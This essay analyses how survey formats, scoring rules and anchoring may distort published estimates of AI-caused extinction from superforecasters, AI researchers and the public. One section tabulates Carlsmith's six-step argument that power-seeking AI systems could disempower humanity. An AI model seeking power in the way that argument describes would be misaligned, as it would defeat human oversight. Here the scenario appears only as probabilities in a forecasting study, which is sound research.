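The right test is to compare each forecaster's total with the sum of their estimates for separate causes. A sum above the total would be a contradiction, since the causes don't overlap. If such contradictions were common among experts but rare among superforecasters, unpacking could explain some of the disagreement between the two groups. If a forecaster's total were far above the sum, we could read their written reasons to see which causes they had in mind.

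Even perfect consistency wouldn't rule out an artifact. Each XPT participant saw both the total and the separate causes, and could make the numbers agree by raising the total. Many superforecasters had also received training in earlier tournaments that specifically warned against probabilities that sum to more than one, but people can follow that rule without estimating the total any better. A test of unpacking would need to randomly assign people to see either only the total or only the causes. No published study seems to have done this with superforecasters or AI specialists.

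### Multiplying six steps

So far, adding detail has mostly raised estimates, but it can also lower them a great deal if the details are steps that must *all* happen.

The best-known example for AI is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

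| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity loses almost all its power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

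The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes at each step have a large effect on the product. If every probability were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6%. If each were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be almost 13%. This eightfold range is about as large as the final gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters. Yet few people could confidently say whether a given step's probability should be 55% or 65%.

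Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone, calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His favourite example is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

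One of Yudkowsky's complaints is that people don't take the word "given" seriously enough. If Trump had survived five stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver supposed, and the sixth would have been easy. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, and that each of three dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who judges the steps separately will give each 50% and multiply them to get 12.5%. The correct answer is half of 90% × 90% × 90% plus half of 10% × 10% × 10%, which is 36.5%.

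People are also reluctant to say 97%, even about a step that is nearly certain. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, their product is 74%, but someone who cautiously writes 80% for each step gets 26%. A list of steps also describes only one route. Carlsmith's argument covers AI systems that seek power but not people who use obedient systems to commit mass murder, so its product can't be the total risk from AI.

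Support theory gives a reason to expect these errors. Listing six steps that are all necessary for a catastrophe also shows six ways it could fail to happen. This unpacks survival into specific possibilities, which lowers the estimate for extinction.

Multiplying the steps still gives the right answer if the conditional probabilities are right, and a long chain of uncertain steps is unlikely. The forecasters in Istanbul would have done better to consider the invasion of Poland separately before judging both events together. People can also use Yudkowsky's objection as an excuse to ignore any chain whose product seems too low. Carlsmith put one step at 95% and another at 80%, so his numbers aren't all cautious middling ones. To show that 5% is too low, a critic has to say which step deserves a higher number or which route is missing.

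The same method can also raise estimates. We could list what has to go right: companies notice the danger in time, somebody finds a technical solution, every leading developer adopts it, and the solution keeps working as the systems improve. At 80% for each, the chance that all four happen is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster. A person could find every number in both lists reasonable and still get 5% from one and 59% from the other. The lists don't cover quite the same futures, but that can hardly justify such a wide gap.

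The XPT and AI Impacts extinction questions asked for a single probability and didn't require respondents to work through a chain of steps, though some may have done so anyway. A superforecaster who works through the necessary steps could estimate too low, and an AI specialist who pictures one vivid route to disaster could estimate too high, which could widen the gap between their groups. Superforecasters have since judged Carlsmith's steps, but all of them had his argument in front of them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the steps to one random group and ask another only for the final probability. No published study appears to have done that with either superforecasters or AI researchers.

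## Fifty-fifty answers, round numbers and zeros

A person with no idea how likely AI is to cause human extinction can still type a number when a survey asks for one. Some people answer fifty-fifty, while others type zero or a round number that feels small, such as 5%. In a spreadsheet, these answers look the same as answers that took weeks of thought. They also affect some summary figures much more than others.

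### When 50% means "no idea"

In several surveys in the 1990s, suspiciously many people answered exactly 50% when asked to estimate the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this "blip" appeared when people had to come up with a number and vanished when they saw a scale with the possible answers marked on it. The scale gave them no new information about the events, so the blip is an elicitation artifact. Partition dependence could also produce it, since an even split between "it happens" and "it doesn't" is 50%. But people who thought aloud while answering such questions often said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, without meaning it as a number.

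Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Those with less education and less skill with numbers were more likely to answer 50%, because they more often didn't know. Estimates from people who said they didn't know were less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they contained less information about the real risk.

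In the largest test of a remedy, *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018), 5,366 Dutch adults estimated the chances of death, flu and heart disease. A random third typed a number, a third clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and the rest clicked on the same line and then on a magnified section of it. Both line formats produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than typing did, especially among people who were poor with numbers. Answers given on the lines predicted health and behaviour at least as well as typed numbers did, so the lines hadn't just replaced answers of 50% with random ones.

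But earlier comparisons suggest that someone who would have typed 50% to mean "I don't know" may click anywhere on a line instead. If these clicks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they still average 50%, so the blip at 50% disappears but the group's mean stays as high as before. For a question about extinction, it would be more useful to ask respondents what their number means.

One explanation the Dutch survey offered was "No one can know the chances". Saying this about the chance of dying within ten years suggests that the respondent is poorly informed, because mortality statistics exist. But a leading researcher could reasonably say it about extinction caused by AI. So although AI researchers' skill with numbers should make them less prone to fifty-fifty answers, the effect may be smaller on this question than on questions about their health.

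Some people who answer 50% mean it. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, a paper on surveys used in economics, treats only some of these answers as probably uninformative. Deleting every 50% from a survey of AI researchers would also remove the people who think humanity has an even chance of surviving.

### Experts in pollution and pandemics

There is less evidence on experts. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, developed two ways to correct typed answers after a survey. Both estimate how many people would have chosen 50% on a marked scale and spread the excess 50s over other numbers. After checking the methods on their own earlier data, they applied them to judgements from experts in groundwater pollution and in bioremediation (using living organisms to clean up contamination), so they evidently thought experts' answers might need correcting.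 But the methods only estimate what people would have answered on a marked scale, so the results are weaker evidence than an experiment that gave half the experts such a scale.

In autumn 2005, experts met in the United States to prepare for a possible avian flu pandemic. Bruine De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006), in *Expert judgments of pandemic influenza risks*, surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields who attended. Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) gives these medians:

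| Within three years | Medical experts | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| The virus spreads efficiently between people | 15% | 60% |
| The United States has enough vaccine | Under 1% | 15% |
| The United States has enough antiviral drugs | Under 1% | 30% |

Fifty-fifty answers can't have produced the non-medical experts' median of 60%. The median of 17 answers is the ninth, so at least nine of these experts said 60% or more. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers the better explanation that they saw how worried the medical experts were and assumed the probability must be high. Even a probability of 10% or 15% gave the medical experts good reason to worry, because they expected the virus to kill about 15% of those it infected.

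Something similar could happen with AI. A researcher who sees famous colleagues sign a warning about extinction might conclude that they think it is likely, when some of them think it is unlikely but would be terrible. That would raise the researcher's own estimate even if nobody answered fifty-fifty.

The medical experts, at least, gave answers below 1%, not near the middle of the scale, when they thought something would almost certainly not happen. It is hard to say which group AI researchers resemble more, since they are experts on AI but not on extinction.

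### How many AI researchers could have said 50%

AI Impacts lets researchers type in their probability of extinction, which is the format that produced the blip in the health surveys. Its main paper on the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports how many answers reached certain thresholds, but not how many were exactly 50%. For the question that asked 2,704 researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, the paper still gives enough figures to work out the largest share who could have given each of four exact answers for "extremely bad".

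| Exact answer | Largest possible share | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 10% | One in ten answered 25% or more |
| 10% | About 28% | 38% answered 10% or more, including the one in ten above |
| 5% | About 20% | 58% answered 5% or more, and 38% answered 10% or more |
| 0% | 36% | 64% gave more than zero to both the best and the worst outcome |

The limit is looser on the general question about extinction or disempowerment, where the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. That range must include the median, so its upper end is between 19% and 24%, and it most likely runs from 1% to 20%. At most a quarter of respondents can therefore have said 50%.

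We also know that at least one answer was above 50%, because the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around the mean) was 23 points. Given the mean and the range of the middle half of answers, it could have been at most about 21 points if every answer had been 50% or lower.

A few answers of 50% can raise the mean a lot. Suppose 10% of respondents answer 50% because they have no idea, and the rest average 5%. The overall mean is then 9.5%, almost double the average among those with an opinion. The median hardly moves, because ten extra high answers in a group of 100 shift the middle by only about five places.

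The same is true of the real figures. If 10% of the researchers who got the general question had answered 50% without meaning it, leaving them out would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4%. The new median would be the current 45th percentile, the answer that 45% of respondents don't exceed. According to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile for the three direct questions combined is still 5%.

Answers of 50% from people who had no idea can't explain the whole difference between the mean and the median, though. For the mean of the other answers to fall to 5%, these people would have to be a quarter of all respondents. They would then make up the entire top quarter, but some people in that quarter must have answered more than 50%.

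Excluding the same 10% of respondents would also lower the share of researchers who answer 10% or more, from 47% to 41% on the general question. The control question's median of 10% is fragile too, because only 51.4% of its 661 respondents answered 10% or more. Removing about 20 people who said 50% would push the median below 10%. The median of the combined answers from December 2024 is just as fragile, with 51% at 10% or more.

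Fifty-fifty answers can also distort trends, such as the fall in the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes between 2022 and 2023. If one respondent in nine had switched from 50% to 5%, the mean would have fallen by five percentage points and the share answering at least 10% by eleven, with little or no change in the median. Both falls are about as large as the real ones. Many other changes could also explain them, including a real decline in concern. The mean alone can't show whether fewer researchers were worried or fewer wrote 50% when they didn't know.

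Two other results suggest that AI researchers give answers of this kind. AI Impacts asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing improvement or other input. More people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, and AI Impacts suspects that they misunderstood the question. Researchers also chose from a list how likely it was that AI that does research would set off an explosion of technological progress. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was the middle option, "about even chance". Researchers may really be that divided, or many may have picked the middle because they didn't know.

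### Does 5% mean 5%?

Economists who study survey probabilities often assume that people round, so an answer of 30% could stand for anything from 25% to 35%, and 15% for anything from 12.5% to 17.5%. By the same rule, 5% covers 2.5% to 7.5%, and 10% covers 5% to 15%. Two researchers who give the same answer may therefore hold beliefs that differ threefold. That difference matters for a median that has only ever been 5% or 10%, but it is tiny compared with the gap between the public's answers in percentages and in odds.

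The more serious worry is that people write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and would have no obvious reason to write 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%. If 5% really meant a minuscule number, it would be strange for those answers to mean one too, and also strange for many people to sincerely believe in a risk above 10% while hardly anyone believed in one near 5%.

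This is a good argument against ordinary rounding, but it is less convincing if respondents never had a number in mind and chose 5% to express "unlikely, but worth worrying about". FRI's two surveys of the public suggest that some people do this, since many respondents gave something like 5% in one format and a tiny number in the other.

Some researchers still entered decimals below 1%, however. On the question about the next 100 years, the median was again 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 points, most likely from 0.1% to 20%. If so, a quarter of the respondents answered 0.1% or less.

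AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says this has no effect on the median and almost none on the mean. The arithmetic supports this, since the mean would fall by only 0.25 percentage points if the lowest quarter of answers to the general question were all 1% and everyone who gave them meant zero.

### The tournament's zeros

Superforecasters rarely have trouble with small numbers, but some of them answered exactly 0% in the XPT. Participants gave 31 such answers to four questions about extinction by 2100, and 25 came from superforecasters.

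| Cause of extinction | All answers | Zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 | 8 |
| Causes outside human control | 159 | 9 | 6 |

The same person may have given several of these zeros. On the AI question, about 7% of the superforecasters answered zero, compared with just over 1% of the other participants.

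Taken literally, an answer of 0% means that the event is impossible. *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that 0% and 100% are the only forecasts that a single event can prove wrong, because any other number allows either outcome. A forecaster who answers 0% for extinction risks little embarrassment, though, because nobody would survive to see the forecast proved wrong.

These forecasters probably did not all mean zero literally. Five of them gave zero for extinction from *any* cause, including asteroids, one of which helped to wipe out the dinosaurs. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with. They could have entered a tiny positive number, since another participant put AI extinction at 1 in 100 billion and somebody put extinction through nuclear war at 1 in a trillion. But they may have seen no point in typing something like 0.000000001%. A literal zero is a little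 more plausible for AI alone, since some people think that machines could never kill everyone.

The mean and median are almost the same whether a zero means "impossible" or "one in a billion". The difference matters a great deal for the geometric mean, which multiplies all the answers together and takes a root. For example, the geometric mean of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% is 0.1%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so anyone who combines forecasts this way has to drop or replace the zeros. The table shows the consequences for the 163 answers on AI, expressed as a risk per year.

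| Treatment of the seven zeros | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
| Replace with 1 in a million by 2100 | 0.115% | 0.0038% |
| Replace with 1 in 100 billion by 2100 | 0.115% | 0.0023% |
| Replace with 1 in a quadrillion by 2100 | 0.115% | 0.0016% |
| Keep them as zero | 0.115% | 0% |

The geometric mean can therefore change more than threefold depending on how the analyst interprets seven zeros. The effect would be greater for superforecasters alone, because they gave six of the seven zeros but only about half of the answers. Leaving the zeros out moves the median by only three or four places in the ranking, so the superforecasters' published median of 0.38% should change little. The choice of statistic matters even more than the treatment of zeros. Without the zeros, the mean of these forecasts is 22 times the geometric mean.

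A follow-up question could help show what people mean by zero. One version of the health surveys showed everyone a scale that magnified the range from 0% to 1%, and critics objected that it pushed answers down, much as Slovic and Monahan's scale did with clinicians. A later version first showed an ordinary scale and magnified the bottom only for people who had answered between 0% and 1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) report that this reduced the number of zeros and that the more precise answers better predicted people's attitudes and behaviour. FRI or AI Impacts could easily add the same follow-up to their extinction questions, although they couldn't use later behaviour to check whether the extra precision was real.

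When a superforecaster answers an ordinary question with 63% instead of 60%, the extra precision is probably informative. Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts about world politics and rounded them to broad categories of the kind that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very unlikely". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and superforecasters lost the most accuracy. But these were ordinary geopolitical questions, so the result gives no reason to think that a superforecaster can tell a 0.01% risk of extinction from a 0.001% one.

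## Whether skill, incentives and tournament materials protect superforecasters

Superforecasters were chosen for their unusual accuracy on real questions. Someone who wrote 50% whenever they had no idea, or raised an estimate whenever a question named a vivid cause, would have repeatedly lost points and probably not been selected. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists putting top performers into elite teams among the tools for improving forecasts.

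Training may help too. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, gave its forecasters about an hour of reading on probabilistic reasoning. It covered calibration (events you call 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time), base rates (how often similar things have happened before), updating on new information and avoiding common biases. The forecasters probably learned more from a year or two of regular scores than from this reading.

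The XPT then gave participants four months to find each other's mistakes. Karger, who followed the discussions, told Rodriguez and Harris that in some exchanges one person pointed out a forgotten fact and another changed their forecast. Other exchanges reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. The tournament had 59 questions, and one superforecaster thought most of the benefit of discussion came in the first couple of weeks. Discussion can correct a factual mistake, but it is less likely to reveal that a colleague's 0.5% would have been 0.005% in another answer format, because everyone used the same format.

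### Tests of bias

The psychologist Barbara Mellers, who ran the early tournaments with Tetlock, tested whether forecasters respond to the length of time a question covers. She asked how likely the government of Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, was to fall within three months or within six. Tetlock and Gardner describe the results in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month answer implied by the three-month one |
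|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column assumes the risk is the same in each three-month period. Regular forecasters gave almost the same answer for both periods, while superforecasters raised theirs by nearly as much as that assumption implies.

In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters laboratory tasks that tested whether their judgements obeyed the rules of probability, stayed the same for similar cases and differed for dissimilar ones. Superforecasters beat or tied with less accurate forecasters and undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The ties show that forecasting skill doesn't bring an advantage on every test.

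These results are good evidence that superforecasters are less prone to some elicitation artifacts on ordinary questions. However, answers to the Assad question were between 15% and 41%, and the question covered six months at most. Extinction by 2100 involves a much smaller probability and a much longer period, and forecasters could have learned very little about it from their past scores.

### What scores teach about tiny probabilities

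Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 squared).

Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a million, and a forecaster answers 1%. The event almost certainly won't happen, and then the score is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. If it does happen, the score is 0.99 squared, or about 0.98. The average score to expect is therefore

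0.999999 × 0.0001 + 0.000001 × 0.98 ≈ 0.000101

A forecaster who answers exactly one in a million can expect about 0.000001. So overestimating the risk 10,000-fold costs only about 0.0001.

The expected Brier penalty for a wrong forecast is the square of its distance from the true probability, regardless of the ratio between the two. Answering 40% when the true chance is 30% adds a penalty of 0.01, as much as a hundred of those 10,000-fold overestimates. A forecaster who wants a better Brier score therefore does best to work on questions near the middle of the scale and ignore those near zero.

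Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't help much with very low probabilities either. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, they have reason to suspect that 1% was too high, because this would occur only about one time in twenty if 1% were right. Equally strong evidence that one in 100,000 is too high would require about 300,000 events.

The tournament's designers knew about this problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, published three months before the XPT began, recommended a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The table compares the expected cost of three mistakes under the two rules. (Their version of the Brier score is twice the one used here, which doubles every Brier cost but doesn't affect the comparison between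 mistakes.)

| Forecast | True probability | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.082 |

Logarithmic scoring penalizes the 10,000-fold overestimate almost half as much as the ten-point mistake, instead of a hundredth as much. It penalizes a 10,000-fold underestimate far more, and a forecaster who answers zero for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. But even this rule barely distinguishes between the smallest probabilities. The penalty for answering one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million is less than 0.0001.

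Karger and colleagues also wanted participants to practise on simulated worlds with probabilities below 1%, and warned that even experienced professionals shouldn't make such judgements unprepared. In his later interview, Karger said the XPT had largely avoided the question of which scale to use for small probabilities and had followed the standard approach.

A forecaster can still make a sensible estimate of a very small probability without having been scored on one, for example by calculating asteroid risk from past impacts. Superforecasters are probably better at this than most people, and they may be better at breaking an unfamiliar problem into parts. But there is no similar record for AI extinction, so they have to rely on their intuition for small probabilities, which being scored did little to train.

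### Paid to predict other people

The XPT paid for forecasts on its extinction questions for 2100 only through reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers. This resembles a contest imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. In the version that Karger and colleagues describe, researchers randomly divide excellent forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. If each team expects the other to look hard for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same.

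Paying forecasters to predict superforecasters' answers has worked well on questions whose answers can be checked. In an experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), as Karger described it to Rodriguez and Harris, 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would resolve soon. A third earned money for accuracy, a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers, and the rest had neither incentive. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group without these incentives.

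This supports the use of reciprocal scoring, but it also raises doubts about the XPT's headline figures, which are mainly answers given without a reward. Superforecasters may not need the money, since many forecast for pleasure and care about their reputations. But reputation offers little motivation here, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon.

Karger and colleagues (2025) suggest that tournament participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run, but not for the short run. This pattern fits the idea that the prospect of a score keeps people careful, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only later.

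Reciprocal scoring also can't reward people for correcting an error that everyone shares, though it can reward them for correcting errors that differ from person to person. If the percentage format made every superforecaster's answer to an extinction question a hundred times too high, the median would be a hundred times too high as well, and the participant who predicted that median would win. The experiment with 1,500 people couldn't reveal this weakness unless superforecasters had a shared error on its short-run questions.

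The predictions could also influence the beliefs participants stated without a reward. Suppose a superforecaster privately thinks the risk is one in 100,000 and expects other superforecasters to say 0.5%. Writing both numbers makes the 500-fold difference obvious. The superforecaster may then raise their own number to 0.05%, either because they conclude that the others know something or because they don't want to look foolish. If many people did this, the answers would converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

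There is little sign of a strong pull of this kind. Experts and superforecasters had to predict each other's forecasts, yet their medians ended about eightfold apart. The most worried participants overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be, so they would have felt less pressure to lower their own. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters, so they evidently didn't adopt the group's typical answer. A weaker pull could still have raised some of the lowest answers. FRI could measure it by asking a random half of forecasters only for their own beliefs.

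### Seven earlier estimates

The material that accompanied the XPT's question on AI extinction listed estimates from earlier forecasts and surveys. There were seven:

- 5%, which appeared four times
- 1 in 10
- "0 to 10%"
- 0.05%

The 1 in 10 estimate came from the philosopher Toby Ord, and the list also included Carlsmith's estimate. Superforecasters and experts both received this material with the question, so even their private forecasts, made before any discussion, may reflect it.

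Karger and colleagues included the list deliberately. They had planned to use Ord's estimates as benchmarks because they thought forecasters should compare their own numbers with outside opinions and balance deference against scepticism. This is reasonable, since earlier work contains useful information. But several of the listed estimates were answers to broader questions. Ord and Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, while the XPT asked only about extinction. A participant who adopted their numbers without adjusting them would overestimate the risk of extinction by their own standards.

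The AI experts' first median was 6%, close to the list's most common number, 5%, while the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The list may have anchored the experts, but it included surveys of people much like them, so they might well have said about 5% without seeing it. The superforecasters may have resisted anchoring, but a median far below 5% doesn't show that they did. If they would have said 0.01% without the list, then 0.5% is a fiftyfold increase.

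Participants' accounts suggest that the list influenced some people and not others. In one exchange that Karger remembers, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Another participant reported that perhaps one in eight people in their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's argument and put in their own numbers. Someone who had put the risk of AI extinction at 22% suspected that many participants didn't want to go above 10% because they saw it as the most extreme respectable view. If so, the list could have lowered the highest answers while raising the lowest.

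The lowest number on a list may influence answers as much as the most common one. After the experiment in which the public's estimates fell sharply, FRI gave people another list of example risks without the rarest ones. Several respondents then chose the lowest number on it. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or were trying to say that the risk was very low. Some superforecasters went far below 0.05%, so they didn't all treat it as the minimum. Nobody seems to have compared superforecasters who saw the seven estimates with others who didn't, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown.

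### Eleven orders of magnitude

Superforecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 varied widely, which suggests that incentives and anchors did not pull them strongly together. The highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The 29 AI experts' estimates were much closer together, and all but two outliers lay between one in a thousand and near certainty.

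The experts' narrower range doesn't necessarily mean that they use numbers more consistently. Only three orders of magnitude separate one in a thousand from certainty, while estimates below one in a thousand can spread over any number of them. When the same experts estimated the probability of AI extinction by 2030, their median was 0.02% and their answers also spread over roughly ten orders of magnitude.

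A wide spread in superforecasters' estimates could come from disagreement about AI or from different habits for putting the same belief into numbers, and we can't tell which from the spread alone. One superforecaster may think AI will remain an ordinary tool for the rest of the century while another expects it to outthink and outfight humanity, and their estimates should then be very far apart. But two superforecasters who both think extinction is "extremely unlikely, though I can't rule it out" could also write 0.1% and 0.00001%.

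*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* gives the spread of predictions for several risks, with superforecasters and experts pooled and answers of zero excluded. The table converts its yearly figures into risks by 2100. Nine in ten answers fall between the values in the two middle columns.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 37% | 390,000 |
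| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 4% | 5,700 |
| Causes outside human control | 1 in 6.6 million | 1% | 66,000 |

Real disagreement could explain why the answers vary most on AI, since people differ more about AI than about nuclear weapons, which have existed for eighty years. But the answers on causes outside human control differ 66,000-fold, even though forecasters can consult the geological record. Some forecasters may disagree about how to read that record or whether humanity could survive an asteroid impact, but such disagreements are unlikely to explain the whole range. At least part of it probably comes from forecasters using very small probabilities inconsistently, which would also affect their answers on AI.

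Karger suggests that people who give high estimates for one risk tend to give high estimates for others because of an underlying belief about how fragile the world is, though he accepts that some people may be too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything. Forecasters' habits in choosing numbers could produce the same pattern, since someone who writes "one in a million" for anything remote will give low answers on AI, nuclear war and asteroids.

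Asking the same superforecasters again a month later, in a different format, would help separate these explanations. If each person gave roughly the same number both times, the spread would mostly reflect stable differences between people. If someone first wrote 0.1% and later wrote one in a million without any new argument, the change would be due to the response scale. Participants' written reasons could also help, because two people who give the same reasons but numbers a thousandfold apart probably don't disagree much about AI.

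### Ten million deaths or a tenth of humanity

Mellers's question about Assad tested sensitivity to time. A similar test is possible for the number of deaths, because FRI has asked superforecasters about nuclear catastrophes of two sizes. In the XPT, they gave a median 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period by 2100. In FRI's later study with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risk, a different group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045.

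The deadlines differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If the XPT's 4% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, about 1.1% of it falls in the 21 years between the later study and 2045. Superforecasters would then have given about the same probability to 800 million deaths as to 10 million. (A figure of 0.01% by 2050 sometimes appears in this comparison, but that is the XPT's median for nuclear *extinction*.)

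Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, but many wars could kill 10 million without killing 800 million, and a few bombs on large cities might be enough. A death toll of at least 10 million should therefore be clearly more likely. The superforecasters gave the two nearly equal probabilities, which suggests that they were thinking of "a terrible nuclear war" both times and paid little attention to the number of deaths.

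They may instead have expected most of the danger to come late in the century. If they consider the smaller catastrophe five times as likely as the larger one, the larger one would have a probability of 0.2% by 2045. The other 3.8 percentage points would then have to fall between 2045 and 2100, making the yearly risk about seven times higher after 2045 than before. Superforecasters' median estimates for nuclear extinction rise in a similar way, from 0.001% by 2030 to 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, which implies a yearly risk about ten times higher after 2050 than before 2030.

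Superforecasters' estimates rise about seven- to tenfold with each later deadline, even though the first extension adds twenty years and the second adds fifty. They may really expect a much more dangerous second half of the century. But people would also produce this pattern if they moved up one step each time on a scale of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, as the clinicians in Slovic and Monahan's study seem to have done on their printed scale.

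When superforecasters answered about both outcomes in the same tournament, their median for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 was higher than their median for extinction. For AI, the medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of between five and six. For nuclear war, the ratio was 54. But seeing both questions together makes it easy to give the worse outcome a lower number, so their answers don't show what they would have said about either outcome alone. A clean test would randomly assign each superforecaster a threshold of either 10 million or 800 million deaths, with the same deadline for both groups.

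## What this does to the gap between lay and expert estimates

The gaps between the estimates of the public, experts and superforecasters are all based on answers given as percentages. Another format could change the gaps a lot, depending on how far it moved each group's answers. FRI has measured that shift only for the public, but we can calculate how far the other groups' answers would have to move for the gaps to shrink or reverse.

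### A model of the gap

The odds experiment changed the public's answers by a huge factor, not by a fixed number of percentage points. It therefore helps to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that each order of magnitude counts as one step:

log(stated estimate) = log(belief) + susceptibility × format effect

The format effect is how many orders of magnitude higher the public's estimates are when given as percentages rather than as odds. For AI extinction, the percentage estimates were 600,000 times higher, or 5.8 orders of magnitude. A group's susceptibility is the share of this effect that its own answers show, so it is 1 for the public and 0 for a group whose answers don't depend on the format.

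"Belief" here only means the answer a group would give in odds after reading FRI's example risks. Nobody knows whether that answer is closer to what people really think than their percentage answer is, but starting from the percentages would give the same predictions about how the gaps change. "Format effect" covers both the odds and the examples, because FRI introduced them together.

Subtracting one group's equation from another's gives the gap between them:

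gap in stated estimates = gap in beliefs + difference in susceptibility × format effect

Suppose two groups both believe that the risk is one in a million, and the format effect is four orders of magnitude. A group with a susceptibility of 0.5 would give answers two orders of magnitude higher, at 1 in 10,000, while a group with a susceptibility of 0.25 would give answers one order of magnitude higher, at 1 in 100,000. The survey results would then show a tenfold gap between the groups, even though they hold the same belief.

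The model is crude because it shifts every estimate in a group by the same factor, when someone who has defended an estimate of 50% for years is very unlikely to switch to one in a million. But it shows which unknown numbers matter.

### Three ways the groups could move

The table starts from the XPT medians and shows what each group would answer in odds under three assumptions. Only the percentages and the public's answer in odds come from surveys.

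| AI extinction by 2100 | In percentages | In odds, if all groups shift equally | In odds, if only the public shifts | In odds, if experts shift half as far as the public and superforecasters a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Domain experts | 1 in 33 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 33 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 263 | 1 in 158 million | 1 in 263 | 1 in 7,300 |

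If every group's estimate falls by the same factor, the ratios between them stay the same. The experts' estimate is still eight times the superforecasters', and the public's is still five times. But all the estimates are much lower, so AI extinction would appear to be a very remote risk rather than one of the greatest dangers of the century.

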